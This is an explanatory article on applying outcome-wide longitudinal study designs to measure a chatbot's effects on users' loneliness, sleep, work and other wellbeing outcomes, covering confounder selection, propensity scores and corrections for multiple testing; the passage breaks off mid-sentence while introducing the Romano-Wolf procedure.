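# Outcome-wide studies of a chatbot's effects on user wellbeing

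## What is an outcome-wide study, and why apply one to a chatbot?

An outcome-wide longitudinal study follows a group of people over time and estimates how one factor in their lives, called the exposure, affects many later outcomes. Epidemiologists developed the design for questions such as whether parental warmth in childhood affects depression, smoking and social integration in middle age. They apply the same statistical adjustments to every outcome and report all the results together, including those that show no effect.

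A chatbot can be an exposure too, and it might well improve some parts of a person's life while harming others. Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot most evenings. Each conversation eases her distress, but over a month she sees her friends less. She also uses the chatbot to draft reports at the office, and her work improves. A researcher would record a benefit by measuring her mood after each chat, but a harm by counting her evenings out. Both results could be right, but neither would show whether she is better off overall.

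Published results already differ in this way. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI companion, an app that acts as a conversation partner, relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI tool every day for 28 days. The participants found the chats pleasant, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, but they ended the month lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. A study that measured only how much they liked the chats would have reported a success. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) gave distressed women in Mexico access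 to an AI mental health app for six months. Afterward, the women had better mental health, slept better and missed less work. The studies tested different products on different people, so their results need not conflict.

### What it means for a chatbot to have an effect

The word "effect" has an exact meaning in this field. Consider one user and one outcome, her loneliness score a month from now. She has two possible scores: the one she would have if she used the chatbot, written Y(1), and the one she would have if she did not, written Y(0). Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The chatbot's effect on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can ever observe it, because she will either use the chatbot or not, and one of the two scores will never exist. Researchers therefore aim for the average of the difference over a population:

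E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E stands for the average. An outcome-wide study estimates one such quantity for each outcome on its list.

Comparing people who use the chatbot with people who don't can be misleading, because the two groups may have differed to begin with. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Of 1,000 people, 500 are lonely at the start of the month and will score 7 out of 10 for loneliness at the end of it, while the other 500 will score 3. If 400 of the lonely people use the chatbot and only 100 of the others do, users will average 6.2 and non-users 3.8. That 2.4-point gap could be mistaken for an effect of the chatbot. It disappears if the researcher compares users with non-users separately among people who started the month lonely and people who didn't.

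Loneliness at the start of the month is a confounder in this example: a prior variable that influences both the exposure and the outcome and so distorts the association between them. The remedy is to compare like with like. If A is the exposure (1 for users, 0 for non-users) and c is a particular combination of prior characteristics, such as age, health and earlier loneliness, the researcher relies on this equation:

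E[Y(1) − Y(0) | c] = E[Y | A = 1, c] − E[Y | A = 0, c]

The left side is the causal effect among people with characteristics c. The right side is a difference that researchers can compute from the data. The two are equal only if, among people who share c, those who took up the chatbot and those who did not would have fared the same under the same conditions. The data cannot prove this, so a researcher can only measure many well-chosen characteristics and argue that nothing important is missing.

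Reverse causation occurs when the outcome influences the exposure. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen (2018), in *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference*, illustrate it with marriage: married people are happier on average, partly because marriage makes people happier and partly because happy people are more likely to marry. A single survey cannot separate these two effects. Reverse causation is also a concern with chatbots, since lonely people have a reason to look for company. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months and found signs of influence in both directions, though the direction depended on the measure. On a single question about emotional isolation, rising chatbot use predicted rising loneliness. On a broader scale of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted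 later increases in chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory, but a team using only one of these measures could have reported influence in only one direction and misled readers.

### Where the design came from

The argument for looking at many outcomes is older than the method's name. In *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, Greenland (2005) objected that health-policy research too often estimated what would happen if one disease vanished, which no policy achieves. Real interventions change several things at once, and he wanted analysts to estimate those changes together. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, proposed "outcome-wide epidemiology" as an approach for the whole field. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen then gave a detailed template in *Outcome-Wide Longitudinal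 Designs for Causal Inference* (2020), the journal version of their 2018 manuscript.

VanderWeele and colleagues argue for outcome-wide studies partly because some exposures both help and harm, as hormone replacement therapy does. Combined oestrogen and progestin raised the rates of stroke and breast cancer among postmenopausal women and lowered the rates of hip fracture and colorectal cancer. A doctor who had read about only one of these outcomes might prescribe it freely or stop prescribing it, depending on which one. Seeing all the outcomes together is better, but people can still disagree about how to weigh them. In February 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved new labels for six hormone replacement therapy products, removing cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from their most prominent warning. VanderWeele and colleagues also cite a paper on divorce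 and weight loss. They find the association plausible, since newly single people may want to date again, but think it matters little compared with divorce's other effects on people's lives. A report on the minutes a chatbot saves at work could likewise miss effects that matter more to its users.

Outcome-wide studies also encourage honest reporting. Journals are reluctant to publish a paper that finds only a null result, but an outcome-wide paper reports null results in the same table as its other findings. Knowing that a chatbot leaves sleep unchanged would be useful, provided the study was large enough to detect a change.

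Using the same control variables for every outcome also makes it harder for a researcher to select favourable results. Someone who analyses loneliness in one paper and life satisfaction in another can try several sets of controls each time and keep whichever gives the more welcome answer, perhaps without realising it. With a shared set, controls that make the loneliness result look better may make another look worse. VanderWeele and colleagues admit that this leaves loopholes, since a researcher can rerun the entire analysis with different controls or drop outcomes that came out badly. A company studying its own product would have an obvious motive to do either, so fixing and publishing the outcomes and methods before anyone sees the data matters more there than in most academic work.

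An outcome-wide study also makes effect sizes easier to compare, because it measures all the outcomes in the same people. When loneliness results come from one group and work results from another, a difference between them may reflect the groups' ages or incomes. Researchers usually put the effects on a common scale by expressing each in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people differ on that outcome. Even on this scale, a tenth of an SD of loneliness may matter far more to someone than a tenth of an SD of output at work.

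Researchers now use the design on a large scale. *Childhood maltreatment and health in the UK Biobank* covers 414 outcomes. The Global Flourishing Study, a panel survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and one territory, supplies the data for a coordinated series of papers. Each paper takes one exposure and examines 56 main outcomes about a year later. Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026) describe the common method in *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study*. They acknowledge that covering many outcomes means studying each in less depth, and that a model built for one outcome alone might estimate that outcome better.

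In *On the potential for misuse of outcome-wide study designs*, Vansteelandt and Dukes, two statisticians who welcomed the template, raised a more serious objection. Each added outcome is another chance for bias from a missing confounder, a badly specified model or people who skipped a question, and the usual corrections for testing many outcomes account only for chance. Suppose an exposure has no effect on anything, but bias shifts every estimate by one standard error, the typical size of its sampling error. Their formula gives a 17 per cent chance of a false finding with a single outcome. With 25 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one is about 37 per cent, even after a strict correction that should hold it to 5 per cent. They advise putting most of the effort into modelling who receives the exposure, because the same model can be used for every outcome. The objection is strong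 for chatbots because the reasons people start using them are hard to measure.

### Why not scan many exposures instead?

A researcher could also reverse the design by choosing one outcome, such as loneliness, and testing it against many possible causes, such as chatbot use, social media, remote work, poor sleep and evenings with friends. Geneticists have had great success with this approach, testing hundreds of thousands of genetic variants against a single disease. Some epidemiologists have proposed doing the same with environments and habits in what they call exposure-wide studies.

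VanderWeele and colleagues think the analogy fails because a person's genetic variants are fixed from the start and do not alter one another, whereas habits do. If a woman's chatbot use keeps her at home, her evenings with friends are a mediator, a step on the path from the exposure to the outcome. Similarly, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that among users of the companion platform Character.AI, less time with other people in person accounted for most of the link between sustained use and lower wellbeing. If a researcher uses both chatbot use and evenings with friends to predict loneliness in one regression, the regression compares heavy and light users who go out equally often. The estimate for chatbot use then leaves out any harm the chatbot does by keeping people at home, which may be most of the harm.

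Adjusting for a mediator, such as how often people go out, can introduce bias. Depression also keeps people at home, and it makes them lonely. Among people who rarely go out, those who do not use a chatbot are more likely to be staying in because they are depressed. If the study does not measure depression, chatbot use will look protective against loneliness in that group even if it has no such effect. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, and every mediator in the regression can introduce it.

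Testing the exposures one at a time avoids some of this, but each exposure then needs its own list of confounders, because different things come before each one. For example, a researcher would want to adjust for earlier chatbot use when studying the effect of seeing friends, and for earlier time with friends when studying the effect of chatbot use. According to *Relevance and challenges of exposome studies for environmental health research*, a review of work on environmental exposures, most one-at-a-time studies have used the same list for every exposure, although they could tailor it.

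Studying a single exposure makes it manageable to choose what to control for. The characteristics that precede a person's chatbot use are the same whether the outcome is sleep, income or loneliness. The researcher can therefore draw up and defend a single list of them, broad enough to include the causes of all the outcomes, though it may still be incomplete. VanderWeele and colleagues accept that an exposure-wide study can work with three rounds of data. The researcher controls for every exposure from the first round, tests one exposure at a time from the second, and takes the outcome from the third. That design suits someone who wants to know what drives loneliness, whereas a company or regulator responsible for a chatbot already knows which exposure to study and wants to know its effects.

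### Detecting a change and explaining it

In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) propose judging AI products by their effects on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, in both the short and long term. They expect companion chatbots to do lasting damage to relationships, even where the chatbots relieve loneliness for a while, and they call for rigorous evaluations, ideally randomised trials. But a trial takes time and tests the product as it was when the trial began, and companies change their chatbots often. An outcome-wide study might instead use data from people who are already using the current version.

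An outcome-wide study of a chatbot has to detect changes in users' wellbeing and attribute those changes to the chatbot. Suppose a company surveys its users every month and finds them lonelier in the month after it releases a new model. The company first has to establish that the rise in loneliness is real and not a chance result among dozens of outcomes. It then has to rule out other explanations, such as the onset of winter, an advertising campaign that brought in lonelier customers, or contented users no longer answering the survey. More users and better statistics will help a great deal with detection but much less with attribution, because a biased comparison stays biased however many people are in it.

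VanderWeele and colleagues rank the evidence for a causal claim, with a single survey at the bottom and a randomised trial at the top. In between, a study is stronger if it adjusts for people's prior characteristics, stronger still if it also adjusts for their earlier level of the outcome, and strongest if it adjusts for their earlier exposure as well. They usually give an observational study little weight unless it adjusts at least for earlier outcomes. To study a chatbot's effect on loneliness this way, researchers need to know how lonely people were before they started using it, but a company's conversation logs begin with the first conversation.

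## How is an outcome-wide analysis carried out?

Suppose a university team surveys the same 6,000 adults in January, April and July to learn how regular chatbot use affects people. In January, the team asks about their backgrounds, health, personalities, social lives and current chatbot use, along with 20 outcomes, including loneliness, life satisfaction, sleep and work. In April, it records who uses a chatbot on most days. In July, it asks about the 20 outcomes again. Chatbot use in April is the exposure, the July answers are the outcomes, and the January answers are the controls.

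*Outcome-wide Causal Inference in the NZAVS* (Bulbulia, 2022) uses this three-wave layout to plan a study of how the size of a religious congregation affects wellbeing, with data from a New Zealand panel survey. *Positive affect during adolescence and health and well-being in adulthood* uses the same layout. Separating the waves in time helps establish what could have caused what. Loneliness in July cannot have caused anyone to use a chatbot in April, but loneliness in January could have, so the team needs data on it.

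### The assumption behind the comparison

For each outcome k, the team wants the average of Yₖ(1) − Yₖ(0), the difference between people's July scores with and without April use. The data can supply it only if users and non-users with the same January characteristics are comparable, which statisticians write as

Yₖ(a) ⫫ A | C

where A is April use, C is the set of January characteristics and ⫫ means "is independent of". Epidemiologists call this assumption "no unmeasured confounding" and economists call it "selection on observables". The team also needs a condition called consistency: the score it sees for a user has to be that person's Yₖ(1). This is harder to satisfy than it looks if "use" covers both drafting emails and confiding in a chatbot every night, because Yₖ(1) then has no single meaning.

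VanderWeele and colleagues hold that researchers can sometimes defend the no-confounding assumption, which many economists doubt, but they accept that the assumption is weaker in some fields. People choosing an occupation often have a sense of where they will succeed that no dataset records. In medicine, a doctor often makes the decision, using much the same information as the researcher later finds in the records. Chatbot use looks more like the choice of an occupation, because people try a chatbot, notice whether it suits them, and carry on or give up. The assumption is therefore harder to defend in a chatbot study than in a study of a prescribed drug.

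### Choosing the covariates

Controlling for everything that precedes the exposure, as some statisticians recommend, can create what epidemiologists call M-bias. Suppose that people who love gadgets tend to use chatbots and own sleep trackers, and that poor sleepers also tend to buy trackers. The trackers affect neither chatbot use nor sleep. Among tracker owners, those who don't care for gadgets mostly bought one because they sleep badly, and they are also less likely to use a chatbot. If the team controls for tracker ownership but hasn't measured earlier sleep or love of gadgets, chatbot users will seem to sleep better even if the chatbot has no effect.

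Some researchers control only for common causes of the exposure and the outcome, which can leave out a useful variable. Suppose social anxiety draws people to chatbots and also leaves them with fewer friends, which makes them lonely. The survey records how many close friends people have but not their anxiety. If the number of friends does not affect chatbot use, it is not a common cause of chatbot use and loneliness. Controlling for it would still remove the confounding, because in this example anxiety affects loneliness only through friendships.

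The "disjunctive cause criterion" handles both cases. Under this criterion, researchers control for any variable, measured before the exposure, that causes the exposure, the outcome or both. The team would leave out the sleep tracker and keep the number of friends. If some set of the measured variables is enough to remove confounding, the set chosen this way is enough too. But often no set is enough, and for that situation *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) proposes two changes to the criterion.

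Researchers leave out of the controls any known instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the exposure and has no connection with the outcome except through it. Suppose some phone contracts come with a free chatbot subscription, and people choose their contracts for unrelated reasons. Among people on the same contract, the free subscription no longer explains differences in chatbot use, so unmeasured reasons, such as a personal crisis, account for more of those that remain. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* calls the result of controlling for the contract Z-bias. In a simple linear model where the contract accounts for half the variation in use, controlling for it doubles the bias from the unmeasured crisis. When researchers cannot tell whether a variable is an instrument, VanderWeele and colleagues suggest controlling for it or running the analysis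 with and without it.

The other change is to add proxies for unmeasured common causes. A survey that doesn't measure social anxiety might still ask whether people avoid phone calls. Avoiding calls may not itself affect chatbot use or loneliness, but controlling for it will usually remove some of the bias from anxiety. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* recommends the modified criterion but warns that some confounding will probably remain, and that software for choosing controls may reject the best available set because it is imperfect.

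With 20 outcomes, the team keeps every January variable that causes chatbot use or any of the outcomes, apart from known instruments, and controls for all of them in each of the 20 analyses. VanderWeele and colleagues want a single list partly to stop researchers from choosing whichever controls make each result look best. They have three other reasons. Researchers might disagree about whether income affects sleep, but few would deny that it affects at least one of the 20 outcomes. The outcomes also influence one another, so a variable that mainly affects sleep may also affect work. And a single list makes the results easier to report. Because the list is long, the study usually needs thousands of participants.

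VanderWeele and colleagues offer a checklist drawn from several disciplines. It covers demographic details, income, education, employment, neighbourhood, social integration, physical and mental health, exercise, smoking, drinking, happiness, loneliness and sense of purpose. They think researchers most often neglect parental warmth in childhood, personality, political affiliation and attendance at religious services. The list dates from 2020 and contains nothing about technology. A team studying a chatbot would probably want to add how comfortable people are with new software, whether their jobs require a chatbot, and whether they already see a therapist.

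Few datasets contain all of this. VanderWeele and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the overlap between variables, since a missing variable causes bias only through the part of it that the measured ones fail to capture. The team can gauge this by dropping a measured variable, such as income, and checking whether the estimates change. With a rich set of controls, they often barely change. But this check is informative only about missing characteristics that resemble the measured ones. For example, a break-up in February could lead someone to use a chatbot by April and also make them lonely in July, and the January survey could not have recorded it.

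### When to measure them

Time spent with friends can be a confounder or a mediator, depending on when the team measures it. Before participants start using the chatbot, it is a possible confounder, because people who spend little time with friends may be both lonelier and more inclined to take up a chatbot. After they start, it may be a mediator, because the chatbot may affect their loneliness by changing how much time they spend with friends.

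Suppose chatbot use leads people to give up one evening a week with friends, which raises their score on a 10-point loneliness scale by 0.4 points. Talking to the chatbot lowers the score by 0.1 points, so the overall effect is a 0.3-point increase. If the team controls for evenings out in July, it will find that the chatbot reduces loneliness by 0.1 points. This correctly estimates the effect the chatbot would have if it left people's social lives unchanged, but someone deciding whether to use it or offer it to the public needs to know the total effect.

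Researchers have made this kind of mistake when studying education's effect on happiness. Many analyses control for income, occupation and marriage, all of which education can affect. VanderWeele and colleagues report that these analyses do not find an effect, while longitudinal analyses that account for the order of events do.

Evenings out in April are harder to classify. A woman who started using a chatbot in March may go out less because of it, or she may have started because she was already going out less. The team avoids this problem by controlling for her January answer instead. But an old answer may not reflect her situation well when she started, so a longer gap between waves allows more confounding. VanderWeele and colleagues would ideally measure the controls shortly before the exposure.

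With only two waves of data, researchers have to measure the controls in the same wave as the exposure. Padgett and colleagues therefore run two models for each outcome in the Global Flourishing Study. One controls only for demographic and childhood variables, most of which an adult's current habits are unlikely to have changed. The other adds 79 characteristics from the same survey as the exposure, condensed into seven summary scores called principal components. The smaller model is more likely to leave confounding in the estimate, while the larger one is more likely to control for mediators, the characteristics through which the exposure affects the outcome. If a chatbot's estimated effect shrank sharply in the larger model, researchers could not tell whether the extra controls had removed bias or part of the effect. The seven scores also capture only about half of the variation in the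 79 characteristics, so they adjust for someone's earlier loneliness only approximately. Padgett and colleagues found, however, that adding more scores made little difference to their results.

### Controlling for earlier outcomes and earlier use

A person's loneliness in January is likely to be the strongest confounder of the relationship between chatbot use and loneliness in July. Controlling for it makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Of two people with the same score in January, one may have been recovering from a bad autumn while the other was getting steadily worse, and the second may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

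Controlling for January *use* helps with this and makes the result easier to interpret. Suppose 2,000 of the 6,000 people already used a chatbot in January. By April, 500 of the 4,000 non-users have started and 400 of the 2,000 users have stopped. Controlling for January use means the team compares starters with non-users who didn't start, and continuing users with those who stopped, instead of comparing all 2,100 April users, most of whom already used a chatbot in January, with everyone else. If January use were the only control, a linear regression would average these two comparisons, giving the first a weight of 58 per cent and the second 42 per cent. Starting and continuing may have different effects, so the team would do better to report the two comparisons separately as well.

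Adjusting for earlier use also limits confounding by stable traits. For example, introverts may be both lonelier and fonder of chatbots. Among people with the same history of use, introversion can bias the result only if it also predicts who changes their use between January and April. VanderWeele and colleagues make this argument about conscientiousness and attendance at religious services, and it seems reasonable for personality. It is weaker for events such as a bereavement or a new job, which tend to change people's habits.

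Studying long-standing users can mislead in another way. If a chatbot upsets some people in their first weeks and they stop using it, the users who remain will be those it suits. A study of current users may then find a benefit even though starting to use the chatbot does harm on average. Epidemiologists therefore distinguish "incident" exposure, which has just begun, from "prevalent" exposure, which was already under way.

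Controlling for earlier use brings these advantages but makes estimates less precise. In this example, adding January use would raise the standard error by about a third, other things being equal, because fewer people provide a useful comparison. The loss of precision is much greater when habits hardly change. VanderWeele and colleagues cite a study of religious attendance and mortality in which attendance changed only slightly over four years. The researchers could control for earlier attendance because they had more than 74,000 participants. Controlling for earlier use can also be a problem if effects take longer to appear than the study lasts. If the exposure is a feature that did not exist in January, the team can skip this control, since everyone's earlier use was zero.

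These steps account for the ranking of study designs mentioned earlier, which runs from weakest to strongest:

| Design | How the team would carry it out | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-sectional study | Ask about use and outcomes in a single survey | An association, usually with no way to tell which came first |
| Longitudinal study with prior covariates | Relate April use to July outcomes, controlling for January characteristics | Use comes before the outcome, and similar people are compared |
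| The same, with baseline outcomes | Also control for January loneliness, sleep and so on | Reverse causation becomes less likely |
| The same, with prior exposure | Also control for January use | Stable differences between people matter less |
| Randomised trial | Assign people to use a chatbot or not by chance | The groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured |

In their 2018 manuscript, VanderWeele and colleagues called this ranking a "hierarchy of evidence". In the published version, they describe it more narrowly, as a ranking of how plausible the no-confounding assumption usually is. The narrower description is better, because a study can control for earlier use and still measure loneliness badly. Even the trial's place at the top depends on people following their assignments and staying in the study. VanderWeele and colleagues also allow exceptions lower in the ranking.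 For example, a study can do without baseline outcomes if reverse causation is implausible, as it might be if an employer gave a chatbot to every worker in one office regardless of how they felt.

### Fitting the regressions

After these decisions the statistics are fairly simple. For an outcome on a continuous scale, such as loneliness, the team fits

E[Yₖ | a, c] = αₖ + βₖa + γₖ′c

Here a is April use (1 or 0), c is the list of January controls, and γₖ contains one coefficient for each control. The team wants to estimate βₖ, the difference in outcome k between users and non-users with the same January characteristics. If the no-confounding assumption holds and the equation describes the outcome correctly, βₖ is the chatbot's average effect on that outcome. The team fits the equation 20 times, changing only the outcome. Fitting all the linear equations jointly would give the same estimates,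 because they have the same controls.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone sleeps badly, the team can use logistic regression:

logit P(Yₖ = 1 | a, c) = αₖ + βₖa + γₖ′c

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so this equation yields an odds ratio, which readers easily mistake for a ratio of risks. If 75 per cent of users and 50 per cent of non-users sleep badly, users are 1.5 times as likely to sleep badly, but the odds ratio is 3. The two ratios are close only when the outcome is rare. Padgett and colleagues therefore use modified Poisson regression, which estimates the risk ratio directly. The risk ratio still depends on how the researcher words the outcome, since in this example users are 1.5 times as likely to sleep badly but half as likely to sleep well.

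For counts, such as days off work, the left side becomes log(E[Yₖ | a, c]).

The team divides each continuous outcome by its standard deviation (SD) so that effects are expressed in SDs. If loneliness has an SD of 2 points, an effect of 0.3 points becomes 0.15 SD. In a group whose loneliness scores vary less, with an SD of 1 point, the same effect would be 0.30 SD. VanderWeele and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the standard deviations too. The results table gives every estimate with its confidence interval, p-value, and E-value, which indicates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away the result.

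### Should each outcome have its own model?

Each of the 20 regressions can misrepresent how people's January characteristics relate to the outcome. Loneliness may fall with age and then rise again, while the equation fits a straight line. Income may matter for sleep only among people who work nights, while the equation applies the same income effect to everyone. Vansteelandt and Dukes warn that the resulting biases can accumulate, and they consider it essential to base the analysis on propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that someone with given January characteristics uses a chatbot in April. The team estimates the scores once and uses them for every outcome, comparing users with non-users who have similar scores.

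Vansteelandt and Dukes draw a parallel with randomised experiments, where the researchers know each person's probability of exposure because they set it. They would treat dropout the same way, using a single model of who misses the July survey to analyse all the outcomes.

VanderWeele and colleagues accept propensity scores as an alternative and note that reusing them for every outcome is convenient. They think the scores may work better than ordinary regression when the exposure is common but many of the outcomes are rare. They also caution that matching users to non-users by score can leave the groups less well balanced, because a long shared list includes many controls that are irrelevant to any given outcome. A more basic worry is that if the single propensity-score model is wrong, all 20 results may be wrong. Vansteelandt and Dukes acknowledge that risk, but reply that researchers who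 have to build 20 models will probably take less care over each.

Their preferred analysis combines the two approaches. The team first models April use, letting a selection method such as the Lasso discard January variables that do little to predict it, and calculates each person's propensity score, P̂. For each outcome it then selects the variables that help predict that outcome, Zₖ, keeping April use in the model throughout. Finally it fits

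E[Yₖ | A, Z] = αₖ + βₖA + λₖP̂ + γₖ′Zₖ

and tests whether βₖ is zero. The propensity score protects against a common error. Suppose a recent job change strongly predicts chatbot use but only weakly predicts loneliness. A method that looked only at loneliness might discard it and leave the estimate biased. In this procedure, the job change still has an influence through P̂.

Each outcome now has its own list of controls, which VanderWeele and colleagues advise against. Vansteelandt and Dukes answer that a fixed procedure selects the controls, so a researcher cannot try several lists and keep the one they prefer. That seems a fair answer if the team commits to the procedure in advance. However, a method that searches for predictors of chatbot use would readily pick the free phone contract, the kind of instrument that VanderWeele's criterion excludes, so the team would have to remove known instruments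 before starting. A propensity score also cannot adjust for a break-up that no one recorded.

Vansteelandt and Dukes also worry that outcomes the chatbot doesn't affect will hide the ones it does. In one of their examples, a study with a single, truly affected outcome has about a 35 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Their formula implies that adding 24 unaffected, independent outcomes, with a standard correction for testing all 25, cuts the chance of finding anything to about 11 per cent. They propose a global test first, which turns the regression around and predicts chatbot use from all the outcomes together:

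logit P(A = 1 | Z, Y₁, …, Y_K) = β′Z + θ₁Y₁ + … + θ_KY_K

If the chatbot affects none of the outcomes and Z removes all the confounding, every θ should be zero. The team would conclude that the chatbot affects something only if a joint test of whether every θ is zero and at least one test of a single outcome are both significant. Requiring both stops researchers from adding outcomes just so that a collection of borderline results becomes jointly significant. The team could then interpret the individual results without further correction, though if the first step gives a false positive, many of those results may be false positives too.

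Finally, Vansteelandt and Dukes recommend using the questionnaire to measure as many predictors of every outcome as possible, in case some also predict the exposure. Researchers who study one outcome tend to think hard about its causes, and they fear that those who study 20 will think less carefully about each. In the chatbot panel, the team might ask about night shifts in the January survey because they affect sleep. But night shifts may also predict chatbot use, since people who are awake at three in the morning may have fewer friends to talk to and more reason to open a chatbot.

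## How are many outcomes tested without too many false alarms?

The university team's 20 regressions produce 20 p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the exposure had no effect on that outcome and the model were otherwise correct. Researchers usually call a result significant, or positive, when its p-value is below 0.05. With this threshold, each tested outcome that the exposure does not affect has a 5 per cent chance of producing a false positive.

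Suppose chatbot use affects none of the 20 outcomes and the tests are independent. The team will get 20 × 0.05 = 1 false positive on average. The chance that all 20 tests are negative is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive. A team that publicised its most striking result would probably be reporting an effect that does not exist.

### Error rates and corrections

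Statisticians measure the problem in several ways. If V is the number of false positives and R is the number of positives of any kind, the main error rates are:

- the family-wise error rate, P(V ≥ 1), which is the probability of at least one false positive;
- the per-family error rate, E[V], which is the expected number of false positives;
- the false discovery rate, E[V/R], which is the expected share of false positives among the positives, counting the share as zero when there are no positives.

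In the example, the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate are both 64 per cent, and the expected number of false positives is 1. The two rates are equal here because every positive is false when the chatbot affects nothing. If some of the effects are real, the false discovery rate is usually lower.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With ten outcomes, a result needs a p-value below 0.005 to count as significant. The expected number of false positives (the per-family error rate) is then at most 10 × 0.005 = 0.05. The probability of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) cannot exceed that expected number, so it is also at most 0.05. Both limits hold however strongly the outcomes correlate.

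Holm's procedure also limits the family-wise rate but detects more effects. The researcher ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, declaring only the results before it positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead. The researcher finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k/m, then declares the results with the k smallest p-values positive.

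Suppose a study of ten outcomes gives the p-values below.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
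| 8 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without correction, seven results are positive. Each test had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive if the exposure did not affect its outcome, but nothing limits errors across the whole set. If the exposure affected nothing and the tests were independent, a study like this would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

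Bonferroni leaves two positives and Holm three. With either method, the researcher can name those outcomes and say that the procedure produces one or more false positives in at most 5 per cent of studies. VanderWeele, Mathur and Chen point out that the researcher can say something stronger. After two Bonferroni positives, the researcher can conclude that at least two real associations exist, again with an error rate of at most 5 per cent. If only one existed, at least one of the two positives would be false, and the correction limits how often that happens. The same reasoning lets a researcher using Holm conclude that at least three exist. These are still only associations, because correcting for multiple testing does not remove confounding.

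The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure gives six positive results. Over many such studies, an average of no more than 5 per cent of the positive results would be false, provided the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense. The researcher has a good list of outcomes to investigate, but can't say that the weakest result, with a p-value of 0.028, has a 95 per cent chance of being real.

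VanderWeele and colleagues dislike the ordinary false discovery rate because it counts a study with no positives as having no false ones. If the exposure affects nothing, every positive is false, but the rate can still be 5 per cent because the 95 per cent of studies with no positives add zeros to the average. In the published version of their template, they suggest considering the *positive* false discovery rate, which averages only over studies with at least one positive and would be 100 per cent in this case.

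Researchers keep Bonferroni alongside newer methods because it limits the average number of false positives as well as the chance of having any (the family-wise error rate). Frane (2015), in *Are Per-Family Type I Error Rates Relevant in Social and Behavioral Science?*, simulated trials with 50 people in each group and no real effects. With five outcomes correlated at 0.6, the Hommel procedure, a relative of Holm's method, kept the family-wise error rate below 5 per cent but produced about one false positive for every 15 studies. Bonferroni allowed one for every 20, whatever the correlation. Frane thinks the number of false positives matters when each additional one does harm, as when a therapist claims that a treatment improves several symptoms.

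VanderWeele and colleagues cite Frane but, in both their 2018 manuscript and the published version, define the per-family rate differently, as the mean number of false positives *divided by the number of tests*. By that definition, the rate for the 20 uncorrected tests would be 0.05 instead of 1. They also write that Bonferroni keeps the expected number of false positives below K × α, where K is the number of tests and α is the threshold before correction. For 24 tests at 0.05, that limit would be 1.2. The correction is stricter than they describe, because the actual limit is α, or 0.05.

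### When outcomes are correlated

People who feel lonely also tend to report low mood and less satisfaction with life. If the chatbot users in a sample happen to have had a worse spring than the non-users, several outcomes will look worse together. This correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it concentrates them in fewer studies, so more studies have none. Bonferroni is then conservative. It holds the family-wise error rate below 5 per cent, so it misses some effects that a less strict threshold would catch while keeping the rate at 5 per cent. If all 20 outcomes were copies of one question, they would amount to a single test, and Bonferroni would require a p-value of 0.0025 when 0.05 would be enough.

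Bishop, in *Using multiple outcomes in intervention studies*, explains a way to estimate how many independent tests a set of correlated outcomes is worth. If all N outcomes correlate equally, at r, the formula simplifies to

effective number of tests = 1 + (N − 1)(1 − r²)

Six outcomes that correlate at 0.4 count as 5.2 tests, and at 0.8 they count as 2.8. For 20 outcomes that correlate at 0.25, the formula gives 18.8, so the threshold rises only from 0.0025 to 0.0027. A blog post, *The conservative Bonferroni correction* (2016), similarly argues that with many tests Bonferroni is nearly exact unless the correlations are very high. It suggests that people confuse correlation between effects with correlation between chance errors. A chatbot may affect loneliness and mood in similar ways, but the family-wise rate depends on whether their chance errors move together. In the university team's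 regressions, the relevant correlation is what remains after controlling for the January characteristics, which may be much weaker than the correlation between raw scores.

Researchers can let the data determine the threshold with the Romano-Wolf procedure, which VanderWeele and colleagues recommend and Fréget and colleagues used in their French trial. For linear regressions like the university team's, it works as follows:

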